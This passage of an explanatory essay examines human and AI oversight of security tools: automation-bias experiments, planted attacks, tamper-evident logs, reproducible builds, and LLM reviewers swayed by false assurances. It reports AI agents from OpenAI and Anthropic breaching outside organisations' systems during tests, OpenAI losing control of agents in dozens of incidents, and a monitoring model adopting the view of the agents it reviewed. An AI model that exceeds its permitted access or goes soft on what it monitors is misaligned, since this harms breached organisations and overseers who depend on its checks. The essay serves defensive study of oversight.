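Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, which gave OpenAI something to compare its evidence with, but the Medicare portal's operator had noticed nothing. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a review of old training runs. That review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, so the volume of data is a much better excuse for slow discovery here than it was in June.

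Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, from misconfigured tests dating back to April. Up to about four months therefore passed between a breach and its disclosure, but this includes the time Anthropic took to discover the breach as well as the time it took to disclose it, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's nine days.

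More recently, OpenAI has been faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is a single case, reported by the company that was under criticism. OpenAI may also know more than it publishes. According to IBTimes UK, the California complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public by the time of the lawsuit.

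## Which measures keep people informed, and how well they have been tested

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff must pause a run they can't explain within 30 minutes. The rule only helps if somebody looks at the run and doubts the easy explanation. Other measures are meant to make that more likely by changing how people train and work, improving the records they rely on, or adding a second machine to check the first. Psychologists have tested several of the changes to training and work, usually in small experiments. The case for better records depends mostly on how the records work, because a tamper-proof log can be sound even if nobody reads it.

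### Letting trainees see the aid fail

A SOC can warn its analysts that the software makes mistakes or let them experience some. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested both approaches on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could call up tank levels and gas flows to check the aid's diagnosis.

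All participants heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it get all ten right. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only warned | Also saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
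| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

With about ten students in each group, each student accounts for around ten percentage points, but the gap at the first miss is too large to be due to chance. The gap had almost closed by the second miss, presumably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. A SOC would prefer its analysts to learn this in an exercise rather than during a real attack.

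The training did not reduce commission errors. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with little difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, trainees saw wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail, so an exercise for analysts should include both missed attacks and wrong verdicts.

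Telling people about the bias may help with some errors too. In the published version of her experiment with pairs (2000), Skitka and her co-authors report that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias. Bahner's result is compatible with that, since 18% of the better-trained students still overlooked the fault. They took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

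### Planted attacks and manual practice

A SOC can keep up that kind of training by planting harmless imitations of attacks among the real alerts. These plants give the analyst a reason to check alerts even if the aid almost never makes a mistake. Suppose one alert in 20 is a plant, and missing one means two hours of review and retraining. Skipping a check then loses her six minutes on average, while doing it takes five. The main drawback for the SOC is the checking time, since 50 checks a day take more than four hours.

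Planted attacks can also be used to estimate analysts' detection rate, which approval rates can't show. If analysts catch 40 of 50 planted attacks, their detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The estimate is of little use for predicting how well they detect attacks that look different, and analysts may learn to recognise the planted ones.

The evidence that planting makes people more careful is indirect. People pay more attention to automation that fails more often, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off after one correct task. Planting could also backfire, because an analyst who sees drills every day could assume that a real alarm is another drill. OpenAI's staff similarly let a run continue after they had traced a real alarm to a hacking test.

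To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The suggestion follows from her argument that the person who takes over needs more skill than average, but that argument doesn't show that the practice works.

Practice on ordinary alerts would teach an analyst what is normal at her company, but very little about attacks. If she investigates four unfiltered alerts by hand each week, and one in 10,000 is real, she will wait about 48 years on average for a real one. She needs to practise on recorded attacks, mixed with some ordinary alerts so that she doesn't learn to expect an attack every time.

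### Making people answer for their accuracy

Managers often respond to careless checking by making someone accountable for it. Wilkins (*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, 2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people who monitor automation, and accountable participants did better in both. In one, a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance.

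*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Mosier and colleagues had found that imposed accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft. Analysts may be more like pilots than students in this respect.

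The experimenter is usually in the room in such studies, whereas a manager is usually absent at three in the morning. Wilkins therefore told 20 people that someone would interview them after a computer game, and 20 others that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, all three about scores and sharing in the game. They did not differ in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, the measure meant to capture accountability. If there were no real effect, 11 independent tests would still have a 43% chance of producing at least one "significant" result, so this is weak support.

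Earlier research that Wilkins reviews suggests that accountability works best when people know about it before they decide and don't know what answer their audience wants. An analyst whose manager praises short queues knows what answer the manager wants. Telling her after an incident that she had been accountable comes too late to change what she checked.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An analyst who records her own verdict before seeing the software's can't simply adopt it, and she gets practice that automated triage would otherwise take away. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two related ones, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that made them ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to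 the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

If an alert takes 15 minutes without AI and 7.6 with it, a SOC that asks analysts for an independent verdict on every alert loses nearly all the time AI saves. It could instead ask for one on a random tenth of alerts, or only for actions that are hard to undo.

Explanations require fewer resources, but they can also make people more trusting. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking the answer easy compared with doing the task alone. Under the checking rule, if an explanation cuts the time for a proper check from five minutes to one, checking is worthwhile until the chance of an error falls below 1 in 2,400, instead of 1 in 480. By Laplace's rule, the analyst would then have reason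 to keep checking for 2,398 correct answers instead of 478. If the explanation is fluent but she can't verify it in a minute, a proper check still takes five minutes.

Many tools show a confidence score, and people can misread even an accurate one. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, M the cost of missing a real attack and F the cost of investigating a false alarm. The analyst should investigate when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

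p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm takes five minutes of an analyst's time and a missed attack takes 40 hours, she should open any alert with more than about a 0.2% chance of being malicious. That includes an alert marked "3% likely to be malicious", even though it looks safe to close.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose correcting the scores and using this formula to recommend an action. They treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%, and report a large reduction in errors weighted this way. But they tested no analysts. They assumed that analysts who see an uncorrected score escalate only above 70%, and that those who see the proposed display follow its recommendation. The result therefore shows only that a 9% threshold misses fewer attacks than a 70% one, which was already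 obvious. They also add a safeguard that escalates uncertain alerts even below the threshold, but it can never apply because they define the uncertain range as 45% to 55%, which is above the threshold. More than half of the records in their benchmark are attacks, so scores corrected on it would be far too high in a real SOC.

### Agents that teach, and agents that ask

*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consulting company Accenture, describes SHIELD, a prototype meant to give developers back some of the learning they lose when they delegate work to coding agents. SHIELD makes the coding agent record what it changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. Other agents compare the concepts involved with a map of what the developer already knows, initially based on code she wrote herself. If they find a likely gap, they queue a question for her to answer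 when she likes. If her answer is wrong or partial, she gets a short lesson and then another question.

The only reported result for SHIELD is "promising feedback" from colleagues, with user studies still to come. SHIELD relies on the coding agent's account of its own work, and such accounts are sometimes wrong. It also favours concepts that a developer can use elsewhere, whereas much system knowledge applies to only one system. It might include a lesson on retrying failed payments, for example, but probably not the new address of the backups.

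An agent could instead ask for a decision at important points. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. Their agent, Hedwig, learns when to ask from a developer's approvals and refusals. In a small test with the invented history of a cautious developer, it asked six times in 11 file changes, including at all four changes that another AI model judged to need a question. Claude Code, with written rules for the same developer, asked twice, both times at one of those four changes. For an invented developer who preferred few interruptions, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

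No real developers took part in this comparison, and real approvals may be a poor signal for Hedwig to learn from. An approval rate of 90% or more shifted it toward fewer check-ins, and Claude Code's users approve 93% to 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people approved most of those too. An agent that treats each approval as a sign of trust could make fewer check-ins a permanent setting because users click through prompts out of habit. Hedwig's fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, don't have this weakness.

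More prominent warnings are the cheapest remedy, but they have a poor record. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to install a software update that made alerts more visible and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Kahn and colleagues report that the road safety regulator opened a new investigation of the system and its update four months later, and that the effect of the changes was still unclear.

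### Releasing changes in stages

People can be less vigilant if a harmful change reaches few machines and its effects appear quickly. In a staged rollout, the pipeline compares errors and crashes on the first small group of machines with those on the rest, and continues only if the difference stays below a limit. Otherwise it automatically restores the previous version. The comparison also helps an operator look for the cause because, unlike an ordinary alert, it links a symptom to one recent change.

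How much a trial group can reveal depends on how common the fault is. If a change causes visible trouble on a share p of machines, the chance of seeing it at least once among n machines is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A trial on ten machines would reveal a fault that crashes nearly every machine, like CrowdStrike's. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a trial on 100 machines has a 9.5% chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 machines.

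Some changes cause no visible trouble during the trial. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a company that watched its first group of machines for a day would have seen nothing and continued the rollout. A change that switches off a detection rule may make the trial results look better, because the machines report fewer alerts. To catch this, the pipeline has to run a harmless simulated attack on the trial machines and stop the rollout if no alert appears.

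Staging also delays urgent changes, such as a detection rule for an attack already under way. An automatic reversal is another change that analysts need to know about. If the pipeline removes a faulty security patch at night, the machine is vulnerable to the old flaw again, but an analyst who knows only that the patch was installed will think the machine is safe.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

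A tamper-evident log uses a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the data that changes if anyone alters it. Each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an intruder edits Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. An intruder who controls the whole log could hide the edit by rewriting every later entry, so the company regularly sends the latest hash to a separate organisation or machine. Changing an earlier entry then creates a mismatch with that copy.

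This solves one of the four problems with records of changes: someone may destroy or alter them later. If an agent writes a false entry, the log will still preserve it. This also doesn't make anyone read or understand the log. Few of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or examined a log, so for most of the others a better one would make no difference until after an incident.

A company can make log entries more useful by requiring each one to include the reason for the change, the person or agent that requested it, and the names and addresses an analyst would see in an alert. The pipeline could then attach the matching entry to the alert about the backups. The analyst could read the entry in seconds, but she would still need to know whether whoever requested the change was allowed to.

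### Rebuilding a program to expose tampering

The build system typically creates a provenance record by writing down the exact version of the source, the tools and settings, and the hash of the result, then signing it. Customers' machines can then refuse any program whose record is missing or lists the wrong source. This protects against someone swapping the program after the build. But if an intruder controls the build system, the record may list the source correctly even though the program contains code that didn't come from it. Stricter schemes keep the signing key away from the build steps, so a tampered step can't forge the record, though it can still corrupt the program.

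Reproducible builds deal with that problem by letting other people repeat the work.

1. The developer fixes the source, the tools, their versions and the settings, and removes everything that would make two honest builds differ, such as the time of day or the order of files on a disk.
2. Two or more organisations build the program on separate machines.
3. Each calculates the hash of its result.
4. They compare these hashes with that of the official program, leaving out the signature.

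If the hashes match, the program came from that source, unless the same tampering affected every builder. If they differ, someone has to find out why. Customers' machines can compare the hashes themselves and reject a program that too few independent builders have confirmed, so the protection doesn't depend on a person noticing a mismatch.

At SolarWinds, the intruders' software replaced a source file as the build began and restored the original afterwards. In the XZ attack, the code that activated the backdoor was only in the release package.

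| What an independent builder does | SolarWinds | XZ |
|---|---|---|
| Builds from the source that reviewers read | Result differs and exposes the tampering | Result differs, because the activating piece is missing |
| Builds from the published release package | Does not apply, as customers got only a finished program | Result matches and reveals nothing |
| Repeats the build on the developer's own server | Result matches, because the intruders' software acts again | Result matches |

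Rebuilding would have worked very well for SolarWinds in principle, but customers could not have done it themselves because Orion's source code was secret. SolarWinds would have needed a second build system that the intruders didn't control, or an outside company it trusted with the code.

Whether rebuilding would have exposed the XZ backdoor depends on the starting point. Linux distributors commonly built from the release package, and any number of them could have got the same backdoored result. A build from the repository would have differed, but someone would still have had to recognise the difference as abnormal. Jia Tan also had permission to change the repository. If he had put the activating code there too, every rebuild would have matched, because rebuilding only checks whether a program corresponds to its source.

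A tampered compiler like Thompson's would also pass if every builder used it. David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, worked out a test for this called diverse double-compiling. A tester uses an unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler, which may look different from the suspect one but should behave the same way. The tester then uses the new compiler to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the builds are repeatable, this second result should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. Thompson's backdoor would produce a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching backdoor.

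The main burden of making builds reproducible is engineering work. Developers have to find and remove every source of variation, and each later change can introduce a new one. If untampered builds often fail to match, mismatches become another false alarm for people to ignore.

### When a language model checks a tool's claims

Companies increasingly use language models to review the output of security tools. This helps only if the model checks what the tool reports, and Liu and Gao tested whether it does. They worked with static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it and notes, for example, that a value has passed a safety check before the code uses it.

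The study used 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version. Eleven configurations of language models from four Chinese vendors judged whether functions were vulnerable, in 16,572 audits. The code stayed the same while the accompanying notes varied. Some notes were true, and others were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. A model could refute both kinds of false note by reading the function.

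True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances did harm. One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances about the same operations. False alarms, however, improved the same model's accuracy on repaired functions. It correctly cleared 67% of them with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because an alarm led it to look for the check and find it. Its answers contradicted false alarms at least 80% of the time and false assurances at least 28% of the time.

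Accuracy is an awkward measure here, because a model that calls almost everything vulnerable has little room to be misled by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations. The asymmetry is

A = (shift towards "safe" after false assurances) − (shift towards "vulnerable" after false alarms).

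They chose this measure and their hypothesis before testing seven more models. On average, false assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The asymmetry was 16 points (the two shifts don't add up exactly because of rounding), with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. Six of the seven models showed it.

The models could usually refute the assurances when asked. In a separate task that consisted only of checking claims, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. So its main failing was that it didn't look. (An absent check is also somewhat harder to establish than a present one, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.)

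Getting it to look was harder than adding an instruction. The table shows how many vulnerable functions deepseek-chat detected despite false assurances.

| Change to the audit | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | Original functions | 64% | 82% |
| The same | New functions | 38% | 45% |
| Check each claim in a separate step and show which ones the code contradicts | Development set | 59% | 72% |
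| The same | New functions | 54% | 66% |

When the researchers tested the rewording on new functions, its gain shrank to a size that chance could explain. The separate checking step kept its gain, with no loss when the notes were true. It also raised another model's detection rate from 78% to 84%, but that increase, for qwen-plus, may be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that the step works for models in general. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance next to that assurance had no effect. Similarly, the students who called up the decisive readings still followed the wrong diagnosis.

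The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote their own analysis tool, invented the false notes, showed each function without the rest of its program, and ran most models without extended reasoning. Stronger models may be misled less often. Even with the checking step, deepseek-chat missed a third of the vulnerable functions in the final test. The finding still matters for a SOC because a filter's "harmless" verdict is an assurance, and most of the decisions that nobody checks are "harmless" verdicts. A company that adds a model to review those decisions should not give it the filter's verdict first.

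### When is a second machine independent?

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes, and the company blocks a change if either objects. If their errors are unrelated, both miss a harmful change only 1% of the time. More generally, if each has a miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is r, the chance that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. You can't tell what the correlation is from the company names on the two products.

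Two reviewers' misses may be related because one reads the other's verdict, as in Liu and Gao's audits. Two models may also have learned from similar data, or may read the same log after an intruder has edited it. A model can also adopt the perspective of the material it reviews, as METR's AI analyst did with the agents it was reading about. Using models from different vendors would help with similar training data, but not with an edited log.

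Liu and Gao used the same model for the checking step as for the audit, so a company can get some benefit just from giving a model a narrower task and a fresh start. This is a weaker safeguard than an independent check. When checking claims, deepseek-chat still confirmed 10% of the false assurances, and it would presumably confirm many of the same ones again.

The practical way to estimate how independent two reviewers are is to plant harmful changes and count how many of one reviewer's misses the other catches. This requires planting more changes than a company might expect. The first reviewer would miss about ten of 100 planted changes. If the second caught nine of those ten, its true catch rate on changes the first misses could still be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

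For compilers, Wheeler's test doesn't need such estimates, because two untampered builds must produce identical files. No similar standard exists for two opinions on whether an alert is harmless. Both may be wrong even when they agree, and somebody still has to investigate any disagreement.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

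These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Many SOC tools will therefore probably fall outside Article 14 even after those dates.

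In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, non-binding guidance on using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise operators to train staff in the risks of AI, test models continuously, keep people in an oversight role and include AI in their incident response plans.

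An organisation can follow all of these rules and still have overseers who miss most errors. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail, and so did Bahner's, yet 80% of those who had only heard a warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Article 14's explicit requirement on automation bias is awareness, which on this evidence is among the weaker remedies. An auditor could learn more by asking how many planted errors the overseers caught in the past year.

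For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side with the same aid, made about as many errors as people working alone. But if both people see the system's match before they look at the face, they may still both accept a wrong match.
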